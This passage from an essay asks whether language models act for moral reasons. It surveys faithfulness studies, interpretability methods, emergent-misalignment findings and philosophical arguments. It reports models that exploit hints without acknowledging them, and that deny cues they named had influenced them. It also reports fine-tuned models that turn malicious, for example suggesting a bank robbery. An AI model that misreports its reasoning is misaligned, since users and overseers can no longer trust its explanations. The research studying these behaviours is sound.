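2. She asks it again with an added hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, she checks whether its explanation mentions the hint.

acknowledgment rate = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

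For the shopping messages, the hint might be a stray line of code listing "leave her to it" as the expected answer. Suppose the line changes the advice for 40 of 200 messages, and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgment rate is then 25%. The other 160 messages don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the advice.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

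In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into academic multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain why they left out the hints. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints did so more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

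These low rates don't hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found overall acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and for sycophancy hints (53.9%), which appeal to a user's apparent opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers.

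Young takes this gap to suggest that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what came before them. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint. The rates also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. In related work on the same 10,276 changed answers, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

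Passing the test is weak evidence that the rest of an explanation is faithful. A model's explanation could mention the line of code every time and still omit the model's reliance on "elderly". Researchers therefore also look for unfaithful explanations without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases in which models give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's fame and omitted the actual cause.

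### Stated reasons for moral choices

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct version of this test for moral choices in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five models which of two groups of people to save, then added a cue such as "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor elderly people", or the matching cue for the other group. On average, a cue shifted the share of choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating the same questions without a cue shifted it by about 1. Some cues moved choices significantly away from the group they favoured.

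The researchers then asked two of the models whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence them and whether it had affected their choice. The table gives some of the results. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes.

| Model and task | What the cue did | Reply admits an effect | Reply names the cue but denies an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, whom to save | Backfired | 16.5% | 83.4% |
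| GPT-5.2, whom to save | Worked as intended | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Backfired | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Worked as intended | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, whom to save | Backfired | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, whom to save | Worked as intended | 62.3% | 35.3% |

Of the 5,200 replies about cues that backfired, 78% named the cue and denied that it had any effect. GPT-5.2 produced 5,100 of the 5,200 replies, so the finding is mostly about one model, which the researchers tested without its reasoning mode.

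The share of replies that were false could be lower than 78%. When GPT-5.2 chose between young and old people with no cue, it chose the young 57.2% of the time. When the user expressed a preference for saving the old, this rose to 69.9%. The cue could have produced that rise by changing only about 13 choices in every 100. In the other 87, "it didn't affect my choice" could be true in the sense that the model would have chosen the same group anyway. Blandfort and colleagues quote a reply that gives the other group's larger size, three people to two, as the reason for choosing it, and that may well be right for that trial. The replies are still a poor guide to the cues' overall effect, because a user who read them would conclude that the cues hardly mattered.

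Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave other language models a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question, and had them predict the new answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

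gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and seven datasets, most of them medical or commercial, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written for the same answer by other models, even stronger ones.

One of the datasets consists of dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The case shows how an explanation can mislead, because a preference for sparing women fits both choices, while the stated principle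 fits only the first.

A stated reason can help people predict a model's advice without being faithful. Suppose the model that follows only the word "elderly" says it gave its advice because the neighbour needs help. Someone who believed this would correctly predict its advice for 95% of the ordinary shopping messages but only half of the balanced ones. A high gain is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only when the stated reason and other possible reasons would lead to different answers to the new questions, as with swapping the men and women.

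If the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can also test whether writing it changes the answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that judge an action wrong but often choose it anyway when an incentive pressures them to. Llama-3.1 made these choices about 30% as often after being asked to think about what was at stake as it did after a non-moral task of the same length. For OLMo-3, the figure was about 72%. The reductions were nearly the same in scenarios without the pressure. Moral deliberation can therefore change what a model does, but these results don't show which of the considerations it wrote down, if any, caused the change.

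### Testing the direction for a stated concept

Tests of behaviour can't distinguish the direct model from the correcting model, which starts from the word "elderly" and then corrects itself. Both give the right advice for every message, so "because she needs help" would predict their advice equally well. But that explanation leaves out the correcting model's initial assumption about old people. Detecting the omission requires comparing the explanation with the model's hidden states.

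An early method for linking a concept to an output is TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018 for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra", a researcher trains a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones, which gives a direction v. She then measures how the score s for "zebra" responds to a very small step along v:

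sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

Here ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of the hidden state h. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. She repeats the procedure with different random images to check that the result doesn't depend on which ones she used.

For the shopping question, the researcher would derive v from minimal pairs about need, and s would be the score for advice to carry the bags. If the model's stated reasons match its internal states, a step towards need should raise s more reliably than a step in a random direction in messages where the model cites the neighbour's need as its reason. The same step should raise s less in messages where the model mentions only a promise. The sensitivity covers only very small changes, so the researcher would follow it with patching or steering.

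*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its dataset combines each style of moral reasoning with each verdict, so that neither can serve as a proxy for the other. The researchers found almost uncorrelated directions for sensitivity to reasoning style and for the verdict. The style direction had a causal effect of more than one standard deviation. A researcher could use such a direction to start checking whether a model that cites a rule was really responding to rules. However, reasoning style is much broader than a consideration like need, which could appear in either style.

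### Tracing the steps to an answer

A single direction doesn't show how the model got from the message to the advice. Anthropic tried to trace the steps with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Researchers replace the small networks in a model's layers with a substitute built from sparse features, which are easier to interpret. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep the largest contributions. The graph shows features as points and these contributions as arrows.

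When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers checked this path by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The same work contains a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model presumably learned to add in some other way, and learned to explain addition from people's explanations. It could just as easily have learned to explain kindness from what people say about it.

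The reason "because she needs help" matches the model's internal states only if the graph for the advice contains a path from the words about the stairs, through features that respond to need, to the advice. A second graph, for the explanation, should show that the word "needs" came from those features too. If it came only from features for how people usually justify favours, the explanation would be true only by coincidence. Each graph covers one prompt and omits whatever the substitute model fails to capture, and the Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

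### Translating hidden states into words

A simpler approach would be to turn the hidden state into words and compare them with the model's explanation. To get the words, the logit lens takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which turns hidden states into scores for tokens. If "struggling" scores highly in the middle of the network, the model may be representing that the neighbour is struggling. Later methods insert a hidden state into a second prompt and have a model describe it, or train a model to answer questions about hidden states in ordinary sentences.

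A fluent description may owe more to the model that writes it than to the hidden state. Given any trace of a neighbour, stairs and shopping, a language model could guess that somebody needs help. Researchers can check for this in several ways:

- They can compare the description with a guess from a model that reads only the message. If the guess is just as good, the description gives no evidence about the hidden state.
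- They can test it on information that isn't in the message, such as a fact that they trained into one model and not the other.
- They can patch the hidden state and see whether the description changes to match.
- They can have another model rebuild the hidden state from the description alone, and measure how close it gets.

Even an accurate description of an internal state doesn't show that the state affects the answer. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses written descriptions of individual neurons to study the model's activity on 54 moral prompts. It warns that a neuron with an ethical label can rank highly but have little causal effect, and that a small share of such neurons doesn't mean ethics plays a small role. So a description that reads "she can't manage" would count as a match only if it changed to "she can manage" when the message changed to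 say so, and patching the state also changed the advice.

A model might also use a state that never affects what it writes about itself. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. If the state for need produces the advice but isn't verbalizable, the model's statement that she needs help must come from somewhere else, perhaps from rereading the message.

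### Asking the model about its own states

Experiments on introspection test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't get the answer by reading. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time in the best setting. A reply counted only if it reported the injection before naming the concept, because adding a direction can by itself make a model write about that concept.

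Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Mayne and colleagues cite this study in arguing that a model's explanations draw partly on information that an outside observer lacks. The evidence supports a limited and unreliable ability to draw on such information. It doesn't show that a model does so when a user asks why it gave some advice.

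To test that, a researcher would need two runs. In the first, she could remove the model's need state while it responds to a message about need, and check whether the advice and the explanation change. If the advice changes, the explanation will probably change too, because it has different advice to explain. In the second run, she should therefore keep the original advice in the text and remove the state only while the model writes the explanation. This proposed test has no results yet.

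| Advice without the need state | Explanation without the need state | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stops mentioning need | The advice and the explanation both depend on the state, as a faithful explanation would |
| Changes | Still mentions need | The explanation names the right consideration but doesn't get it from this state |
| Stays the same | Stops mentioning need | The state supplies the explanation, and something else may produce the advice |
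| Stays the same | Still mentions need | Neither depends on this state alone |

In the second row, the stated reason did produce the advice, so it meets the definition of a faithful explanation. But the model would give the same explanation if something else had produced the advice, so a user couldn't rely on it next time.

### Building the link in

Developers could build a link between a model's reasons and its explanations instead of searching for one in a trained model. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, suggests that a system's explanations could be based on its moral constraints. He also mentions systems that decide by weighing arguments, which has the advantage of resembling one way people decide.

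Baum and colleagues describe a design of this kind in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). Their agent learns by trial and reward, but a separate component contains explicit normative reasons, works out which of them apply to the situation, and blocks any action that doesn't conform to those reasons. When the agent does something wrong, a moral judge names the reason it should have followed, and the component revises its reasons. Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2025) is a similar proposal.

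In the shopping case, one such reason might be "if a neighbour can't lift her bags, help her". The agent could give this as its explanation, and the explanation would be faithful because that reason ruled out walking past. If the agent ignored a promise, the judge could correct this directly by adding the promise to the agent's reasons, instead of collecting many new examples and hoping that training has the right effect.

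The design assumes that the agent is already told whether the neighbour can lift her bags. In a simulated world, the designer can supply that fact. With ordinary messages, a neural network would probably have to supply it, and the network might respond to the word "elderly" rather than to whether she can lift them. The agent would then accurately report that it applied the rule about neighbours who can't lift their bags, but the report wouldn't show that the word had triggered the rule.

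McDowell would also expect any list of reasons to handle some cases badly. Revising the list case by case partly answers this, since the designers don't have to get it right at the start, but they need a judge whose own reasons are sound. And since the component only rules actions out, the agent may still seek the largest reward among the remaining actions. A person who chose this way could meet every obligation to the neighbour without being generous.

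### People misreport their reasons too

Human explanations would fail some of the same tests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. This resembles GPT-5.2's denials that the cues it named had influenced it. In both cases, some of the denials could be true, since shoppers who would have picked the same pair anyway were right to say that its position hadn't influenced them.

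Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators found something similar in moral judgment. They told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with no harm to anyone. Most people condemned it and cited dangers that the story had ruled out, such as birth defects. When an interviewer pointed this out, many dropped the reason but said they just knew the act was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and takes it as evidence for his view that intuition usually comes before reasoning. Royzman and colleagues (2015) object that many participants didn't believe the act was harmless. If so, the harm they cited may have been their real reason.

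People can also respond to good reasons that they can't state. Cullity, in *Stupid Goodness*, takes his title from a line in *Paradise Lost*, where the sight of Eve's innocence leaves Satan "stupidly good" for a moment. Among his ordinary examples are people who recognise a face without being able to describe it, and people who know just what to say to defuse an awkward moment without being able to explain why it works. On his account, someone responds to a reason if they meet three conditions:

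1. They are sensitive to the fact that gives them the reason.
2. Because of this sensitivity, the situation seems to them to call for a certain response.
3. Meeting the first two conditions causes the response in the right way, so that they would adjust what they do to make sure it was the response called for.

None of these conditions requires the agent to say, or even believe, that there is a reason. Huckleberry Finn could meet all three while sincerely denying that he had any reason to help Jim. It is disputable whether a situation can seem any way to a language model, but a researcher can look for the nearest equivalents: a state that tracks need, a later state that favours helping because of it, and advice that changes suitably when the need does.

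The third condition also excludes a mistake that is easy to make with a chain of thought, which is to treat a reason that contributed to the advice as the reason it was based on. In Cullity's example, a man remembers his wedding anniversary and sees that his wife would like a phone call. This starts him thinking about the marriage, and he picks up the phone to ring a divorce lawyer. The anniversary was a reason to pick up the phone and helped cause him to do it, but it wasn't the reason he acted on. A model could likewise start from the neighbour's need, move on to how grateful she would be and what she might do in return, and recommend carrying the bags for the sake of the favour. It would then be a mistake to explain the advice by her need, which contributed to it but wasn't what it was finally based on.

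A model can therefore respond to a good reason even when its explanation is unfaithful. It might advise carrying the bags because a state that tracks need is active, then explain that climbing stairs is good exercise. The explanation would be wrong, but the advice would still respond to the consideration that moves a generous person. An accurate explanation can also report a bad reason, as when a model correctly says that it was responding to the word "elderly".

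Cullity still thinks we owe explanations to the people our actions affect, as a way of treating them with respect, although someone who tries hard to explain and fails need not be at fault. He also points out that irrelevant factors systematically influence human moral judgment, so a person who can't say what makes her judgment right has less cause to trust it. Likewise, someone who asks a model for advice about a neighbour has less cause to trust the advice if the model's explanations are unreliable. The assurance then has to come from experiments on the internal states that produce the advice, which few users can run.

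## What a virtue requires beyond one correct response

If experiments showed that a state representing the neighbour's need had produced the advice to carry her bags, the model would have given that one piece of advice for the reason that moves a generous person. But a generous person would also help a stranger with a broken boiler the following week. She notices need that nobody has pointed out, and she is sorry that her neighbour is struggling. Aristotle's condition of a firm character concerns this whole pattern of action, attention and feeling, which one response can't establish.

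Tests can easily fail to measure attention, meaning whether a model notices a need on its own. The shopping question already points to the need because it is about whether to help. In a harder test, the user would ask for the quickest way to the station and mention in passing that the stairs are blocked because the neighbour has got stuck halfway up with her bags. A model could give a good route without mentioning the neighbour, whereas a generous friend would probably ask about her first.

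### Do people have stable characters?

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that people have traits like this. Gilbert Harman (in papers from 1999 on) and John Doris (in *Lack of Character*, 2002) argued from experiments in social psychology that small features of a situation often predict behaviour better than character does.

Isen and Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. Darley and Batson (1973) sent theology students to give a talk, on a route past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those running late.

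Harman suggested that ordinary character traits may not exist. Doris allowed for narrow ones, such as honesty in exams, but thought few people are honest in general. Finding a dime is no reason to help a stranger, so it resembles the word "elderly" in the shopping messages. If finding a dime explains who helps, people fail the same kind of test that a model faces with that word.

The dime result has proved hard to repeat, but the wider pattern doesn't depend on it. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May tested thousands of schoolchildren for cheating, lying and stealing, and found that behaviour on one kind of test correlated with behaviour on another at only about 0.2. The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to findings like this by looking at averages. If single acts correlate at r, the average of n acts correlates with the average of n others at:

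nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and n = 20, this comes to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. So one act can be a poor guide to the next even when a person's overall record is a good guide to their future record. Researchers can easily collect a long record for a language model. But the model that follows only the word "elderly" would also have a very consistent record, so an average can show that a disposition is stable without showing which disposition it is.

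Virtue ethicists mainly reply that the experiments record what people did, not what they took to be a reason. A late student may not have noticed the man, or may have noticed him but thought mostly about the audience waiting for the talk. These are different failings, and the second may not be a failing at all if the audience had a strong enough claim on the student. Virtue ethicists add that virtue is an achievement, so they never expected most people to have it. This protects the theory but makes it less useful, because a trait that hardly anyone has does little to predict behaviour. But they are right that a virtue depends on what someone responds to, which behaviour shows only indirectly.

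### What internal evidence of a trait would look like

Researchers can use a language model to examine a question the student experiment left open. If the need state stays inactive when the user is in a hurry, the model has failed to detect the need. The model has detected the need if the state is active, even if the hurry stops that state from affecting the advice.

Finding a single need state in a single message would be far from enough to show a trait. Researchers would first check different kinds of need for the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They would then add pressure, such as a user who keeps insisting that the neighbour isn't worth the bother. The advice should stay the same if the user merely insists, but change if the user adds a real reason, such as having a bad back.

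Developers and users ask models to play many characters, so another test is whether generosity persists across roles. An actor playing a miser can still see that the beggar on stage is meant to be hungry, and a model playing a sarcastic assistant might joke about the stairs and still recommend carrying the bags. If the need state affects the advice only when the prompt describes a kind assistant, generosity belongs to that role more than to the model.

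Finally, researchers could train the model further on something unrelated, such as tax law, and then repeat the ablations and patches. The correcting model could fail this test.

No published experiment has applied all of these tests to an internal state that represents a virtue-related reason. Existing work studies rankings of virtues, personality traits and characters.

### Rankings of virtues

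*Virtue Semantics*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies how much models value some virtues over others. It scores each virtue's relative importance by several methods whose results should agree. For the models whose scores agreed well enough, it then tests whether a combined score predicts what they choose when two virtues conflict.

All the models tested, from the Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 families, were inconsistent to some extent. Even the most consistent model's ranking didn't fully match its choices in simple dilemmas. These models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

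The disagreement between methods is more damaging because it suggests that part of the ranking comes from how researchers ask. The mismatch with choices is harder to interpret. McDowell's kind person puts someone's right ahead of another person's hurt feelings in one case, but might put the feelings first if the right were trivial. Someone with good judgment may therefore have no fixed ranking that predicts her choices, and a model that always put justice ahead of kindness would look consistent but judge badly.

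### Trait directions and ways of talking

A more direct approach looks for traits in hidden states. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from only a description of the trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical method. The model is instructed to have the trait and, separately, to have its opposite, and the vector is the difference between its mean hidden states under the two instructions. Yu and colleagues also used a difference of means for moral foundations.

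The textbook describes two main uses for the vector. Researchers can steer a model with it, for example to suppress a trait that further training introduced by accident, or monitor how strongly the model's hidden states point along it.

Suppose a researcher built a vector for generosity this way. The model told to be generous would recommend more help, but it would also sound warmer, use more exclamation marks and say "of course" more often, and the difference of means would include all of this. Adding the vector could make the model recommend carrying the bags of a neighbour who wants to carry them herself. A vector can therefore predict and control how a model comes across without representing anything a generous person responds to.

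*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the relations among many trait directions match those found in millions of human impressions of personality. So if people tend to see kind acquaintances as patient, the directions for kindness and patience should be close together. A model would learn these associations from text written by people. The associations are knowledge about character, which a novelist can have without being kind or patient.

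*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) reports the experiment that does most to control for wording. They studied the Big Five, the standard broad traits of personality psychology, in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of someone high in the trait and the other of someone low in it. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. They then steered the model with each candidate feature and kept those that changed its answers in the right direction. A clear change on one test question was enough.

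Zhang and colleagues then reworded the pairs and checked the features again. They also steered the model while it advised users on realistic situations, where the model had to choose between options that reflected more or less of the trait.

| Trait | Feature active in high / low reactions, out of 500 each | After rewording | High-trait advice when steered down / unsteered / steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
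| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 63% / 71% / 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 | 83% / 87% / 90% |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 40% / 45% / 66% |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 10% / 21% / 44% |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 52% / 52% / 54% |

The features survived the rewording, so they don't depend on particular words. Steering also worked on new situations, though hardly at all for openness, and at least 94% of the steered answers remained usable. By comparison, when Zhang and colleagues steered towards neuroticism with an ordinary difference of means, only 14% of the answers were usable. The same features had mixed effects on a separate test of social skills. Agreeableness, for example, helped with managing anger but hurt performance on some tasks that require assertiveness.

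That is decent evidence of something like a trait, at least for extraversion and neuroticism. The evidence is weaker for agreeableness, the trait closest to generosity. Its feature was inactive in about 60% of the agreeable reactions, so that feature alone can't be what they have in common. Telling the model to act as an agreeable person shifted its advice about as much as steering did.

Even a better feature for agreeableness wouldn't show that the model responds to need, because each pair keeps the situation the same and changes only the reaction. The feature therefore tracks how someone responds, whatever the situation calls for. Someone who is too agreeable might go along with the man who wants help emptying his sister's bank account. A feature for generosity would have to respond to a change in the neighbour's situation, and steering with it should make the model more likely to advise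 helping, but only when somebody needs help.

### How narrow training can change a whole character

Some of the strongest evidence for trait-like states comes from models that began behaving badly after training. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using about 6,000 questions for each. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

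Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on their test questions, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. The strongest seemed to correspond to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the corrupted models suppressed such answers. It was active in every corrupted model they examined, and its activity sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did.

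This comes closer to a trait than anything in the work on rankings. One internal feature influences answers about money, medicine and politics in models trained on quite different bad advice. It also changes what the model recommends, which many differences in tone would not do.

A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the harmful training also reduced the activity of other features. Reactivating some of these made the corrupted models behave well again. Yet steering the original model away from them often did little to make it malicious, so good behaviour doesn't seem to depend on any one of them.

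Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected to the features that mattered and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

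It therefore looks as though the models learned stock characters from stories, and narrow training brought out one of them. A villain has aims that he pursues in many situations, as well as a way of talking. This doesn't show whether he responds to reasons. A skilled con man notices loneliness as quickly as a kind person does, but treats it as an opportunity. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a corrupted model's need state still distinguishes the neighbour who can't manage from the one who can. If it does, the training changed what the model does about need but not its ability to detect it. McDowell would probably deny that the con man and the kind person see quite the same thing, but in practice they would clearly differ in the advice they gave a burglar.

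These results suggest that a well-behaved model may not have a firm character. A mechanic who learned some false facts about brakes wouldn't start recommending bank robbery. The change was also easy to reverse. After the training on insecure code, Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with only about 200 harmless examples. Developers routinely retrain models, so a disposition that can't survive retraining is of limited use to the people who depend on it. This is true even if retraining, which rewrites a model's weights, is less like a temptation than a brain injury, which can change a virtuous person too.

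### Training for character

Developers also try to give models a good character, as Anthropic does with its 2026 constitution for Claude. The companies haven't published all the details of their methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and tried it on three small models.

Researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. A larger model acted out each character, and a small model learned to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The small model then wrote about its new character, held conversations with itself, and trained on 12,000 of these texts.

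Maiya and colleagues measured the result without relying on a model's reports about itself. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which one it chose. Another model read the answer and guessed the trait. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the same characters. Maiya and colleagues also report that the new characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by instructions or steering.

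That is some evidence of stability under pressure. But the researchers say the training changes the manner of an answer more than its content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic model joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the loving one gently suggested healthier approaches, but neither helped with the purchase. Maiya and colleagues list only evaluations of outputs, which can't show whether the loving model responds more to need or has just learned to sound tender.

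The shopping pairs could help show whether character training taught a model to care about need or only to adopt a tender manner. A model that had learned only the manner would sound warmer to both the neighbour who can't manage and the one who can, but its advice about them would differ no more than before. If the model had learned to care about need, it should distinguish the two more sharply, and patching the need state should change its advice more than it did before the training.

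### Can a machine act for moral reasons at all?

Some philosophers think that no result of this kind could show virtue, because a machine can't act for moral reasons. An Aristotelian version of the argument goes like this:

1. A virtuous agent does the right thing with the right feelings and in the right way, which means for the right reasons and in the right circumstances.
2. Machines have no feelings.
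3. Even apart from feelings, acting virtuously requires a firm character, which shows itself over a whole life, and machines don't have one.
4. A virtuous person's reasons shape how she sees a situation, whereas a machine calculates its answer from its training data.
5. Recognising what the circumstances require takes practical wisdom, and machines can't deliberate in the way it requires.
6. So a machine can behave as a virtuous person would, but it can't be virtuous.

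The contrast between seeing and calculating is the weakest part of the argument. A neuroscientist could describe a kind person's brain as calculating too, but nobody would conclude that the kind person doesn't see her neighbour struggling. The premise about feelings is much stronger if machines have none, since most virtue ethicists think that someone who helps without any of the appropriate feeling isn't fully virtuous.

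Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, so a machine that runs on rules can't reproduce it. The second would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly:

1. Acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, or else an attitude of taking some consideration to be a reason.
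2. A machine has no such attitudes, because its programming settles its response.
3. So a machine can't act for the right reasons.
4. It matters morally that anyone who kills in war does so for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. They think other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

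Their picture of a machine that follows a list of rules suited much of the technology of the time. Language models learn from examples, and nobody wrote down a rule for recognising a neighbour in need. If a model's weights count as a very long list of rules, then the laws governing a brain would seem to count as one too. The claim that machines have no beliefs or desires is harder to dismiss and doesn't depend on how a machine is built.

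Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, aims at language models directly:

1. Moral responsibility requires agents whose actions express commitments that they can answer for.
2. Such agents need intrinsic intentionality, which means that their states are about something for the agents themselves, and they must be able to regard their actions as their own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
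4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

A thermometer illustrates the second premise. Its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's text is about neighbours only because people use it that way too. Choosing each token at random doesn't make the model's action free, because an action can be unpredictable without being free.

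That last point seems right, but a developer can switch off the randomness and have the model always produce the most likely token, so sampling can't be what prevents a model from choosing either. Keshet also states that models don't sample during training. That isn't true of reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues used in some of their experiments, because the model generates its own answers and receives rewards for them. This weakens an argument based on how models learn, though it doesn't show that the model is committed to anything.

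Some philosophers hold that an agent's choices can be free even if they have causes, as long as the agent responds to reasons. Keshet answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what language models do. Like the objection that everything a network learns is statistical, this answer confuses where a disposition came from with what it now responds to. Researchers can test the latter.

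### Reasons without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that none of the four capacities moral agency seems to need requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it feels like to be the agent. These capacities are acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. The argument challenges a different assumption behind many of these arguments, that only a conscious being can act for moral reasons.

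On Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons must identify what matters morally in a situation, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decisions if the reasons change. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that wouldn't. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury against the short path, so the first two abilities are different. People often use their feelings for all three tasks, but Semler argues that an agent could get information about someone's pain in other ways, and could want others to be well without feeling anything.

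The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to understand why hurting people is wrong. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus without knowing what its suffering is like. That reply is only partly convincing, because the people who understand this have all felt pain of some kind. Semler admits that no known being understands morality without consciousness, and that the claim is somewhat speculative.

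Even if Semler is right, part of the Aristotelian argument still holds. It is about virtue, and a being could act for moral reasons without having the feelings that virtue requires. Semler also doesn't claim that current chatbots are moral agents.

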